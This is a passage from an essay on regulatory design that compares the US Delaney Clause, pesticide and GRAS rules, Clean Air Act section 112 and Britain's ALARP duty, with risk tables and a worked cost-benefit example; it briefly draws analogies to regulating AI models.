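| Impurity in Green No. 6 | 1 in 15 million | The FDA approved the dye |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | The court overturned its approval |
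| Methylene chloride left in decaffeinated coffee | 1 in a million | The FDA let the use continue |
| Saccharin | 4 in 10,000 | Congress kept it on sale |

The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1988) conceded that the ruling gave odd results when compared with *Monsanto* and *Scott*, but advised against a hearing. It argued that the decision covered only colours and that the government's own views were "still undergoing refinement". The Court declined to hear the case.

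### Pesticides in processed food

In October 1988, seven months after that brief, EPA made the same argument about pesticides. The law allowed a carcinogenic pesticide in processed food if its concentration did not exceed the legal limit for the raw crop. But processing can raise the concentration. If grapes contain a pesticide at a limit of 10 parts per million, and drying removes three-quarters of their weight but none of the pesticide, the raisins contain 40 parts per million. A residue above the raw crop's limit counted as a food additive, so the Delaney Clause applied to it.

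According to agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson, EPA decided to allow such residues if the risk was negligible, which again generally meant one in a million. On this basis it kept its approvals for four carcinogenic pesticides: benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. A critic objected in the Los Angeles Times article *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* that the policy gave broad discretion to a "highly politicized" agency.

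EPA had a reasonable scientific case. Whether a pesticide becomes concentrated in raisins has little to do with how dangerous it is, so the clause could ban a weak carcinogen and miss a stronger one. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless overturned the policy in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). EPA had argued that Congress was not thinking of pesticides when it passed the clause, but the judges pointed out that Aramite, the chemical that had provoked Delaney, was a pesticide. They acknowledged that EPA's system might be more enlightened, but said that any change had to come from Congress.

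The ruling also threatened pesticide use on other foods. Californian farmers used benomyl on about 40 crops that went for processing, a state official told the Los Angeles Times (1992). According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, EPA's policy was to cancel the limit for a raw crop if it could not approve the same pesticide in the processed food. A problem with raisins could therefore end a pesticide's use on fresh grapes.

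Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which the House passed by 417 votes to none. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, showed that the Act did not change a word of the Delaney Clause, although newspapers had reported that it abolished the clause. The Act redefined "food additive" to exclude all pesticide residues, so the clause no longer applied to them. In *Monsanto*, a court had let the FDA interpret the same definition to exclude trivial leakage, whereas Congress rewrote the definition.

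Farmers and chemical companies escaped the ban on concentrated residues. In return, the Act applied the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" to both raw and processed food. Before the Act, EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against the risk from residues on raw crops. The Act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children and required EPA to consider the combined effect of different residues.

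Some campaigners thought this was a bad compromise. Food and Water, a group in Vermont, said that 35 pesticides close to a ban would now stay in use, and that "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". Turner, a consumer lawyer who sympathised with the clause, left open whether the new standard would be stricter in practice. He also doubted that regulators could measure a one-in-a-million risk accurately.

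### The threshold of regulation

The FDA turned the reasoning of *Monsanto* into a general rule for packaging. It did so because, as Rulis (1992) explained, the law set no lower limit for chemicals that migrate from packaging into food, and reviewing the tiniest amounts took up the agency's time for almost no gain in health. The agency proposed a cutoff in *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1993) and adopted it in 1995.

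The FDA's cutoff is 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, or half a microgram per kilogram. The agency assumes that people consume three kilograms of food and drink a day, so the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day, or about 38 milligrams over seventy years. FDA scientists chose the cutoff by looking at how potent known carcinogens are. They wanted a dose so low that the risk would probably be negligible even if an untested chemical turned out to cause cancer.

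Chemicals already known to cause cancer do not qualify for the exemption. Rulis (1987) had said from the start that they would need a more formal review. Excluding them keeps the rule compatible with the Delaney Clause, which applies only after someone has found that a substance causes cancer. But a company that uses the exemption does not have to run long feeding studies, so if its substance does cause cancer, that may never be discovered.

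In August 2026 the FDA proposed further changes to its food rules in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), and it is taking comments until December 9. Its abstract describes a requirement that companies notify the agency about ingredients they consider generally recognised as safe. In *FDA's Worrisome Proposal on Toxins in Food Additives*, Farber (2026) called some provisions reasonable but warned that one could expand the use of toxic additives.

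Extending the packaging threshold to ingredients that manufacturers add on purpose would be a bigger step than the 1995 rule. In *Monsanto* the court could ask whether a few stray molecules made a bottle part of the drink, but a flavouring is clearly part of the food. The clause would also still forbid any additive found to cause cancer, whatever the dose.

### Who may relax an absolute rule

The courts let agencies decide what counted as an additive and whether an animal test was sound, but did not let them approve an additive after finding that it caused cancer. Only Congress could permit that, as Arthur Flemming had implied in 1960 when he promised to go back to Congress.

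The FDA had a practical reason for not asking Congress to change the law. After the public outcry over saccharin, Congress had kept that sweetener on the market but left the clause unchanged. Officials took this as a sign that Congress would never rewrite such a popular law, and that they would have to get sensible results by interpreting it. Cooper agreed with the FDA's policy but thought it had acted too soon. He argued that a major change would last only if Congress accepted it, and that by acting alone the agency was risking its scientific credibility and a defeat in court.

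The pesticide law supports his argument. EPA's policy gave industry an exception but offered critics nothing in return, and it lasted less than four years. When Congress made the exception, the critics could bargain for the children's safety margin and stricter limits on pesticides in raw food. The defeat in court probably helped, since it left farmers and chemical companies with no easier way to get the exception.

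Congress was less open about the number, putting the one-in-a-million figure in a committee report but not in the Act. It also changed the standard only for pesticides. Another bill of the same period would have replaced the ban on carcinogenic colours with a negligible-risk standard, but it never came to a vote, even in committee. When the FDA withdrew the six flavourings in 2018, it complained that the clause "precludes FDA from using its expertise", as quoted in the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform*.

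## How absolute rules were avoided, delayed and used by interested parties

Most new food ingredients never come under the Delaney Clause. The clause covers "food additives", and Congress defined that term in 1958 to exclude any substance "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Lawmakers were thinking of things like salt, yeast and vinegar, and saw little point in requiring proof that these were safe.

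### Ingredients that companies clear themselves

FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* describes two ways a substance can qualify as GRAS. Either many people ate it before 1958, or qualified experts generally agree that scientific evidence, most of it published, shows it is safe for its intended use. The scientific route calls for as much evidence as approval of an additive, and for the same "reasonable certainty of no harm". But the FDA must review an additive before anyone may sell it, while a company can rely on experts it picked itself to conclude that a substance is GRAS, then start selling it without telling the FDA.

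The FDA once policed the exemption more closely, which took time and money. In 1997 it began letting companies reach their own conclusions, according to Perrone (2026) in *FDA's new additive list isn't a ban*. Companies could still submit notices voluntarily, and by March 2025 the FDA had filed 1,309. It had no questions about 961, found the evidence insufficient in 23, and was still reviewing 94. The other 231 ended when the company asked the agency to stop its review. A company that does this can keep selling the substance. Ronholm and Hansen (2026) note in *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique for Consumer Reports, that the FDA itself lists this among the voluntary system's failings.

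Nobody knows how many substances companies have cleared without notifying the FDA. The agency's economists assume between 1,000 and 3,000. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study that relied partly on interviews with industry, and the upper one is the economists' own guess. They separately count 1,740 flavourings evaluated by the flavour manufacturers' trade association. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for tighter rules, estimates that companies have used the exemption for 99% of new food chemicals (Kim, *What additives are in your food?*, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, the acting FDA commissioner, gave no percentage but called GRAS the "primary entry point" for new substances (The New Lede, *FDA tightens oversight on foods "Generally Recognized as Safe"*, 2026).

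Earthjustice's *Closing the GRAS Loophole is a Good Idea* cites a study of 451 safety conclusions that companies sent to the FDA. In every case, the experts worked for a manufacturer or its consultants, or sat on a panel that one of them chose. The food industry replies that its reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's. Outsiders can check this claim only for the conclusions that companies chose to submit.

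In 2022 an outbreak of illness from a ready-made meal put 133 people in hospital, and investigators eventually linked it to the ingredient tara flour. The FDA decided only afterwards that the flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

Campaigners who sued the FDA over the exemption also feared that a company could use it to sell a carcinogen. A federal court in New York upheld the FDA's rule in *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al* (2021). According to the National Law Review (2021), the court said that the Delaney Clause governs additives, not GRAS substances, but that the GRAS criteria would probably keep a carcinogen out. This second point is reasonable when the evidence of cancer is public. But if a company's experts have overlooked a study, or nobody has run one, there may be no official who could notice the risk.

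Companies would probably have used the exemption even if the clause had been less strict, because skipping FDA approval also gets ingredients with no hint of cancer to market faster. A ban on AI models with working jailbreaks would have a similar gap if each developer could decide whether its own model was dangerous enough for the ban to apply.

The FDA's August 2026 proposal would make the notices compulsory but would not require approval. According to the law firm Covington (2026), a company could sell a new substance before sending its notice and while the FDA reviewed it. Companies would have a year to report the name, uses and amounts of substances already on sale, but would not have to include safety data. The FDA does not claim that failing to send a notice would break the food law. It would treat a missing notice as a reason to review the substance sooner, which helps only if officials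 learn about the substance some other way.

The FDA says only Congress can require approval. FDA Law Blog's *Governmentally Recognized as Safe* notes that the agency had earlier conceded it lacked explicit authority to require even a notice. Susan Mayne, a former director of the FDA's food programme, called the proposal a reasonable first step towards an inventory, though the agency would still not review most of the ingredients on it. Ronholm and Hansen fear that companies will rush new substances onto the market in time to use the short form. They also object that the FDA would have to prove such a substance unsafe, as it did under the 1906 food law.

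### Old pesticides and new ones

In 1985 EPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how the Delaney Clause would affect pesticides, since the clause still applied to residues that processing had concentrated. The council answered in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987).

The Council's committee started with 53 pesticides that EPA suspected of causing tumours, but had enough data to estimate the risk from only 28. For each of these, it multiplied the amount people might eat by the pesticide's potency. It then calculated how much of the total cancer risk four hypothetical rules would remove. Two of the rules covered only processed foods, though a pesticide that failed there also lost its permission on the raw crop.

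| Standard | Applied to processed foods only | Applied to raw and processed foods |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Risk falls by 55% | Risk falls by 100% |
| One in a million | Risk falls by 35% | Risk falls by 98% |

If applied to all foods, a zero-risk standard would have revoked every permission for the 28 pesticides, while the one-in-a-million limit would have revoked 32% of them.

Covering more foods reduced risk more than making the rule stricter. Extending a zero-risk rule from processed foods to all foods removed another 45% of the original risk. Once a rule covered all foods, tightening it from one in a million to zero removed only another 2%. The comparison is not quite exact, because the narrower one-in-a-million rule counted only the risk from the processed form of each crop, while the broader one also counted the raw form. But the main reason for the difference is that the clause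 could not reduce risk from foods that EPA treated as having no processed form, however strictly officials applied it. Those foods, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables, accounted for about 45% of the estimated risk.

The looser limit worked so well because the risk was concentrated. Ten pesticides on fifteen foods accounted for nearly 80% of it, so a rule could restrict the worst uses and still allow most of the others.

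EPA had also applied the clause unevenly. It had refused permission for new pesticides that were weak carcinogens, but had never used the clause to revoke an existing permission, usually because it lacked good enough data. Uses allowed before 1978 accounted for about 90% of the estimated risk, and EPA had let some uses continue at risks as high as one in 10,000. The National Academies' *Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks*, a chapter of the same study, reports that EPA had examined its files on 115 older pesticides and found that only 23% had all the cancer studies it required. Because of these gaps, farmers went on using older pesticides while the clause kept out newer ones that might have been safer.

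A rule that applied only to new AI models could have the same effect, by keeping people on older models with weaker safeguards.

Fungicides were the hardest case. They accounted for about 60% of the estimated risk but less than a tenth of the pesticide farmers applied. Nine suspected carcinogens made up some 90% of fungicide sales, their risks were broadly similar, and farmers could usually swap one for another. If EPA banned a fungicide with a risk of two in a million and farmers switched to one with a risk of five in a million, the ban would more than double the risk. The committee found that banning fungicides one at a time could increase the total risk in some cases and would reduce it only slightly in many others. Lowering the limits for all the fungicides on a crop at once could cut the fungicide risk by up to half.

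Farmers also could not simply switch to newer products. Pests had developed little resistance to many of the old fungicides, and some of the newer ones often worked only in combination with the old ones.

These numbers are rough. EPA's potency figures were upper estimates that had not gone through formal peer review, and different assumptions could change them by a factor of ten or more. The committee assumed every food carried the maximum legal residue. It left out drinking water and had no risk estimates for 25 of the 53 suspected pesticides. It also ignored the benefits that might lead EPA to keep allowing a risky use, so it expected the real reductions to be smaller than 55% and 98%. It still expected the broader rule to achieve the larger reduction, which is plausible because most of these errors would affect the estimates for both rules.

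The committee said it would not endorse a one-in-a-million standard unless EPA applied it to all pesticides and all foods. Congress moved in that direction in 1996, when it put raw and processed food under one standard.

### Seven air pollutants in twenty years

Unlike the strict pesticide rule, which had narrow coverage, section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 could have applied very broadly, but EPA hardly used it. It required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and then, within about a year, limit each one to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". It did not mention cost.

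That wording was hard to apply to carcinogens. If no dose is completely safe, the only limit with an ample margin of safety might be zero, and a zero limit could close whole industries. But the deadlines started only when EPA listed a pollutant, so officials could avoid the problem by not listing it. By 1990 they had set limits for only seven pollutants: arsenic, asbestos, benzene, beryllium, mercury, radioactive substances and vinyl chloride.

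Officials did act on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, but in 1976 EPA limited emissions only to what the best available technology could achieve. Environmentalists sued, and in 1977 the agency proposed a tighter limit, with zero emissions as the eventual goal. It dropped that proposal in 1985. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA could not consider cost or feasibility at all when there was no known safe dose.

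The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987). Judge Robert Bork wrote that "safe" did not mean free of risk, just as people do not call driving unsafe merely because accidents happen. But EPA could not base its standard only on what industry could afford. It first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, based only on health. It could then consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to go to provide the ample margin.

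In 1989 EPA applied this method to benzene. It presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, and then tried to bring as many people as possible below one in a million. The Act's wording had not changed since 1970, but officials could now apply it without threatening to shut every plant.

Congress rewrote the section anyway in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and set a ten-year timetable for regulating the industries that released them. The first limits would be technology-based. In an industry with many existing plants, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12%. Eight years after setting each limit, EPA would check the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still faced a cancer risk above one in a million, the agency had to consider whether the public needed a tighter limit to have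 the ample margin of safety that the old standard required.

EPA missed many of the new deadlines. By the mid-2000s it had nevertheless issued limits for 174 kinds of industrial source.

John Dwyer, a law professor, used section 112 as his main example in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). He argued that legislators win credit by promising complete protection and leave an agency with the impossible job of delivering it. Officials who cannot carry out the law as written then delay or reinterpret it. Legislators have little reason to fix the law, because anyone who votes for a workable standard appears to be voting to allow some cancer.

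In *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), John Mendeloff argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set workplace limits for so few substances partly because those limits were very strict. A strict limit costs industry more, so companies fight it harder, and officials need more evidence to defend it. Mendeloff would have accepted milder limits to get many more of them. His argument is about strictness in general, not absolute rules in particular, since workplace law has always allowed the agency to consider what is feasible.

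In 1989 the workplace agency tried something close to his advice and issued limits for 428 substances in one rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because officials had not shown separately that each substance posed a significant risk, as the Supreme Court's benzene decision required. A milder standard can therefore also produce few rules if the agency must prove its case one chemical at a time.

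In the 1990 law, Congress loosened the first-stage standard, but it also named the pollutants and set dates, so EPA could no longer avoid a decision by declining to list a pollutant. We can't tell from this history how much each change contributed to the later progress. The history supports Dwyer's view that officials will avoid a duty they consider impossible, but it does not show that a looser standard would have been enough without the list and the timetable.

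### Who gains from a ban

An absolute rule helps campaigners because they have to prove only one thing. The petitions against the six flavourings and Red No. 3 both succeeded, although the FDA thought the substances were harmless as people used them. Under an ordinary safety standard, the petitioners would have had to argue about doses and whether the tumours mattered for humans. A small organisation would sensibly choose the easier argument, but it may then pick the additive with the clearest rat study instead of the one that does the most harm.

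Peter Lurie heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, one of those petitioners. In August 2026 he complained to Kim that the government's general suspicion of additives was distracting it from salt, added sugar and saturated fat, which he thought were more likely to kill people. He was criticising the administration, not his own group's petition, but the same objection applies to a law that singles out additives.

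Competitors can also gain from a ban. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. In the 1960s the sugar industry had a similar interest in a ban on cyclamate, a sweetener much cheaper than sugar. Gary Taubes and Cristin Kearns Couzens reported in *Big Sugar's Sweet Little Lies* (2012) that sugar trade groups had spent more than $600,000 on research into cyclamate's possible dangers. However, Abbott, which made cyclamate, paid for the rat study that ended its use. The sugar companies wanted the ban and profited from it, but that does not prove they caused it.

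Companies already in the market often benefit without doing anything, as the approved makers of DES did until 1962. The makers of older pesticides kept customers they might have lost to newer products. The National Research Council blamed missing data and did not accuse the manufacturers of lobbying. But a company in that position has little reason to pay for a cancer study of its own product, since a finding that the product causes cancer could only hurt the company.

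Approval systems without a zero-risk rule also create such advantages. The FDA notes that packaging manufacturers rarely use the GRAS exemption because they prefer another procedure that gives them exclusive rights. It also expects that the 2026 proposal, if adopted, could shift sales from some manufacturers to others. Companies can gain or lose more under an absolute ban because it removes the banned product completely.

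### The case for a bright line

Defenders of absolute rules answer that flexible standards are easier for industry to capture. If officials may weigh exposure, benefits and cost, a company can lobby over each of those judgments, and it can usually afford more experts than the public can. An absolute rule leaves less to argue about. When political appointees overruled the FDA's food safety centre and approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, a consumer group won in court without disputing any risk estimates. Under a general safety standard, the judges would probably have deferred to the agency.

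The GRAS exemption also supports the defenders of absolute rules, because the FDA had discretion there and let companies judge their own products. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who wanted the 2026 proposal to demand safety data, told The New Lede that such reforms lose force after industry has its meetings at the White House. This is an allegation, but it describes the pressure that absolute rules are meant to resist.

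People who wanted to keep saccharin on the market, however, lobbied Congress despite the clause and won. Defenders of the clause can reasonably prefer that outcome, because members of Congress had to vote in public, while a quiet exception by the agency might have gone unnoticed.

Strict rules can also push companies to invent substitutes or cleaner methods. When the workplace agency proposed in 1974 to allow no detectable vinyl chloride in factory air, manufacturers warned of closures. The agency settled on one part per million. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995 that industry had met this limit for about a quarter of the predicted cost, partly by finding better ways to remove the gas from the plastic. This is good evidence that companies exaggerate the cost of strict limits, but weaker evidence for requiring zero, because the limit they met still allowed one part per million.

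Fungicides were less encouraging. Only four of those registered since 1972 had won more than 5% of the market for any food crop, and some of those four had shown signs of causing tumours. Fungicides often work by damaging genetic material, so it is hard to design one that cannot cause cancer, and a ban cannot produce a substitute that nobody knows how to make. The National Research Council thought that strict enforcement would move research away from carcinogens but might also lead companies to do less research overall.

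The defenders' third argument is that an absolute rule is faster. Calculating a risk for each substance takes years, during which people remain exposed, while an absolute rule should let officials act as soon as they find that something causes cancer. In practice, the clause moved much of the argument to an earlier stage, and EPA spent a great deal of effort deciding whether a pesticide counted as a carcinogen at all. The clause was strict but set no deadline, and the FDA took 35 years to extend its ban on Red No. 3 from cosmetics to food.

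The 1987 study supports the defenders more than they usually claim. It showed that a zero-risk rule with gaps protects people less than a looser rule without gaps, but also that applying the zero-risk rule to all foods would remove the most risk. Defenders could accept every number in the study and ask Congress to close the gaps. But tightening the limit from one in a million to zero would have removed only the last 2% of the estimated risk, while revoking the remaining 68% of the permissions. The committee expected a ban on that scale to leave some growers with no good way to control plant disease.

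## How the British duty to cut risk as far as reasonably practicable works

British safety law rarely sets a level of risk at which an employer may stop reducing it. Under the duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the stopping point depends on the cost of the next precaution, so the remaining risk may be far above or far below one in a million.

### From a mine roof to the 1974 Act

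The test comes from a lawsuit against the National Coal Board by the widow of a miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of an underground road fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure.

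Lord Justice Asquith explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner need not do everything physically possible, but must do more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require, since that would let an owner skip a precaution that cost slightly more than the harm it prevented.

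Parliament put the same phrase into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covers nearly all workplaces and carries criminal penalties. Section 40 keeps the burden of proof on the employer, so thin evidence counts against the employer, whereas in the American benzene case it counted against the regulator.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test to new inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE tells inspectors to presume that the employer will adopt a precaution and to leave it to the employer to argue otherwise.

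The European Commission thought even this was too lenient. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning what was practicable, and the Commission sued Britain for adding that qualification. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007). The judges held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had failed to show how the British wording fell short. The ruling shows that a duty to "ensure" safety, which sounds absolute, need not be a guarantee that nobody will get hurt, although the judges did not say that the two wordings meant the same thing.

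### Three bands of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out how the regulator decides which risks people should have to put up with. It sorts risks into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a given year.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
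| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep the risk there, and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

The figures are guidelines, and the upper limit is very high. A worker who faced a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for forty years would have about a 4% chance of dying on the job. HSE puts the average British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident below 1 in 100,000. Few employers come near the upper limit, so most of the pressure to improve comes from the duty that applies below it.

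The bottom figure, a one in a million risk of death each year, is also looser than the American one in a million, which covers a whole lifetime. Over seventy years, the yearly risk adds up to about 70 in a million.

The employer's legal duty continues even when a risk reaches the lowest band, though people often assume it ends there. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) explains that inspectors may decide a small further reduction isn't worth their time, but that this doesn't remove the duty. Engineers disagree about how useful the bands are. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, is critical of them.

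The framework also doesn't cover whether an activity is worth its risk. When HSE considered nuclear power, it looked only at the safeguards that power stations should have, and left Parliament to weigh the electricity against the risk.

### Why most employers never do the sum

HSE says inspectors can settle the great majority of cases by looking at "good practice", meaning the precautions HSE already recognises as satisfying the law. A factory owner who fits the standard guard to a cutting machine doesn't normally have to estimate how many injuries it will prevent.

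Good practice can come from HSE's own guidance, from British or international standards, or from a trade body. It can also be unwritten, if an industry has a clear and settled way of doing something. HSE discusses it with employers, unions and other government departments before recognising it. Some of it appears in Approved Codes of Practice. An employer who follows the relevant part of a code has complied with the law on that point, but a court will find an employer who ignores it at fault unless they can prove they complied in some other way.

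Good practice can be less demanding than best practice. If three companies install an unusually expensive alarm, HSE does not require everyone else to install it, and the three may later go back to the ordinary standard. New plants must meet current good practice. Owners of old plants have to upgrade only as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean a partial improvement.

This makes ALARP look much like a technology-based standard, with two differences. First, employers may use another method if they can show that it works at least as well. Second, where an accident could hurt many people, following good practice may not be enough, and the employer must then look for further measures and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. In such cases HSE gives sound engineering more weight than arguments that a failure is unlikely.

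### A worked example

Where established good practice doesn't cover a risk, an employer may need to calculate and compare the costs and benefits of reducing it. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views kept by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, gives an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion during its life is about 1 in 4,000.

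| Harm | Number of people | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Serious injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

Removing the risk completely is worth £8,200. The company then multiplies this by a disproportion factor, which is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the disproportion counts as "gross". According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely, even for an accident this bad. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

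Suppose an automatic shut-off system would remove the risk for £60,000. That is about seven times the benefit, so the company has to install it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any system that cost more than £8,200.

If the engineers instead put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 200,000 a year, the benefit falls to £4,100 and the ceiling to £41,000, so the same £60,000 system looks grossly disproportionate. Nobody will observe the plant for long enough to learn which estimate was right.

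HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a company should not rely on a result that passes the test by less than that. Here the cost exceeds the ceiling by a factor of about 1.5, so an inspector could reasonably reject the company's argument unless it had already used a cautious estimate. The company would need a price above roughly £123,000 to make a convincing case.

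The choice of factor matters just as much. HSE says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that it has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative list of what to consider. Its nuclear inspectors started from the factors HSE gave a public inquiry in 1987, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the ceiling in the original example would be £24,600, and the company could refuse the shut-off system.

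The value assigned to a life also changes. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. At that value, preventing the 20 deaths alone would be worth £11,320.

### Can a company calculate its way out?

The example may well make readers uneasy, because it seems to show that a company doesn't have to spend more than £82,000 to prevent a disaster that would kill 20 people. A company that wanted to avoid spending even that could deliberately underestimate the risk.

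HSE doesn't let a company use the calculation to justify a risk in the unacceptable band, or to depart from good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. The company also can't rely on the calculation alone. So it could use the calculation to help decide whether it needs the shut-off system only if such systems weren't already standard practice.

The accounting rules also favour safety. A company may count as a cost any production it loses for good while fitting the equipment, but not oil it will pump later. It must subtract any savings the equipment brings from the total. HSE also wants companies to discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year and future safety benefits by no more than 1.5%, so the costs shrink faster. At those rates, a £1,000 cost in 25 years' time counts as about £423 today, while a £1,000 safety benefit counts as about £689.

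These rules make cheating harder, but they depend on inspectors who can tell when an estimate is too low. An inspector who cannot judge whether the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 can rely on little except good engineering practice.

### Too vague, or too strict?

Companies, by contrast, complain that they can't tell when they have done enough. HSE concedes that the test takes judgment. The courts have added to the uncertainty by disagreeing about what the test is. Lord Mance wrote in a 2011 Supreme Court judgment on an older law, the Factories Act 1961, that "gross disproportion" was "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording, which required only what was reasonably practicable. Lawyers still argue about whether that remark is binding. The trade magazine SHP adds in *Legislation and proportionality* that HSE's favourite authority, *Edwards*, was a civil claim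 for compensation that predates the 1974 Act.

The most detailed criticism of how ALARP works in practice came from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the prime minister set up in 2025 to find ways to build nuclear projects faster. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by its chairman (Fingleton, 2025), reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributed much of the expense to regulation.

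In one of Fingleton's examples, designers of a Japanese-American reactor added high-efficiency air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he meant the limit for the public, the filters would lower the most exposed person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by about five in a billion, on the usual assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. At HSE's current value of a life, that is worth about one penny per person per year. Even if 100,000 people received the full benefit and the company had to spend ten times its value, it would spend only about £11,000 a year. Fingleton calls the change expensive, so ALARP probably never required it.

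In another case, inspectors objected to how high the same reactor would lift its spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a power station with a different design. One suggested alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator accepted the original plan after a long and expensive argument.

Fingleton says this happens because companies treat guidance as orders. Adding a filter is often cheaper than arguing with the regulator about why a plant doesn't need one. Inspectors then treat each new plant's design as good practice and expect the next plant to match it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue with the regulator about earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

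Numerical targets gradually fell in a similar way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wanted to express the "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million a year as a radiation dose. The usual assumption is that each sievert adds a 5% chance of fatal cancer. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR's predecessor lowered some of its targets in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, not because anyone had found radiation to be more dangerous.

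Like the Delaney Clause, which grew stricter as chemists got better at finding traces of carcinogens, ONR's targets grew stricter as the industry got better at reducing risk. But ONR could revise its own guidance, whereas only Congress could stop the clause from getting stricter.

Defenders of the targets reply that the targets only tell inspectors when to stop asking for more safety measures, but Fingleton found that inspectors and operators both treated them as goals. His evidence is limited because he had instructions to speed up construction, he did not attribute the case studies to the people who supplied them, and nuclear power is an unusually cautious industry. Still, his main finding was that most nuclear operators hardly calculated costs at all, and he wanted them to do it more. This is evidence against the fear that companies use cost calculations to avoid safety measures.

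HSE tells inspectors not to demand every conceivable barrier or keep raising standards for their own sake. It also tells them that accidents will still happen even when a risk is ALARP. If the nuclear industry had followed that advice, it would have avoided some of the waste Fingleton describes.

A duty without a fixed stopping point also gives firms a legal reason to keep reducing risk once they are below a set limit, which a limit alone does not. In 2025 HSE reviewed the legal limit on asbestos fibres in the air. Industry experts told it that most firms already kept exposure well below the limit, because the law also required them to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. HSE concluded that lowering the limit alone would probably do little for health, and that training and enforcement mattered more. The experts had an interest in avoiding a stricter limit, so this is only moderate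 evidence that the duty reduced exposure.

### Reform in Britain, retreat in America

Fingleton wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". He also wanted regulators to treat any risk in the lowest band as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. The first idea came partly from a law firm, Burges Salmon. One of its lawyers noted in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) that the recommended test was in substance the one the firm had proposed and would matter well beyond nuclear power.

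Removing that one word would have a larger effect than it might seem. In the chemical plant example, the company had to install a £60,000 shut-off system under a factor of 10. If "proportionate" meant that costs should roughly match benefits, the company could refuse to spend much more than £8,200.

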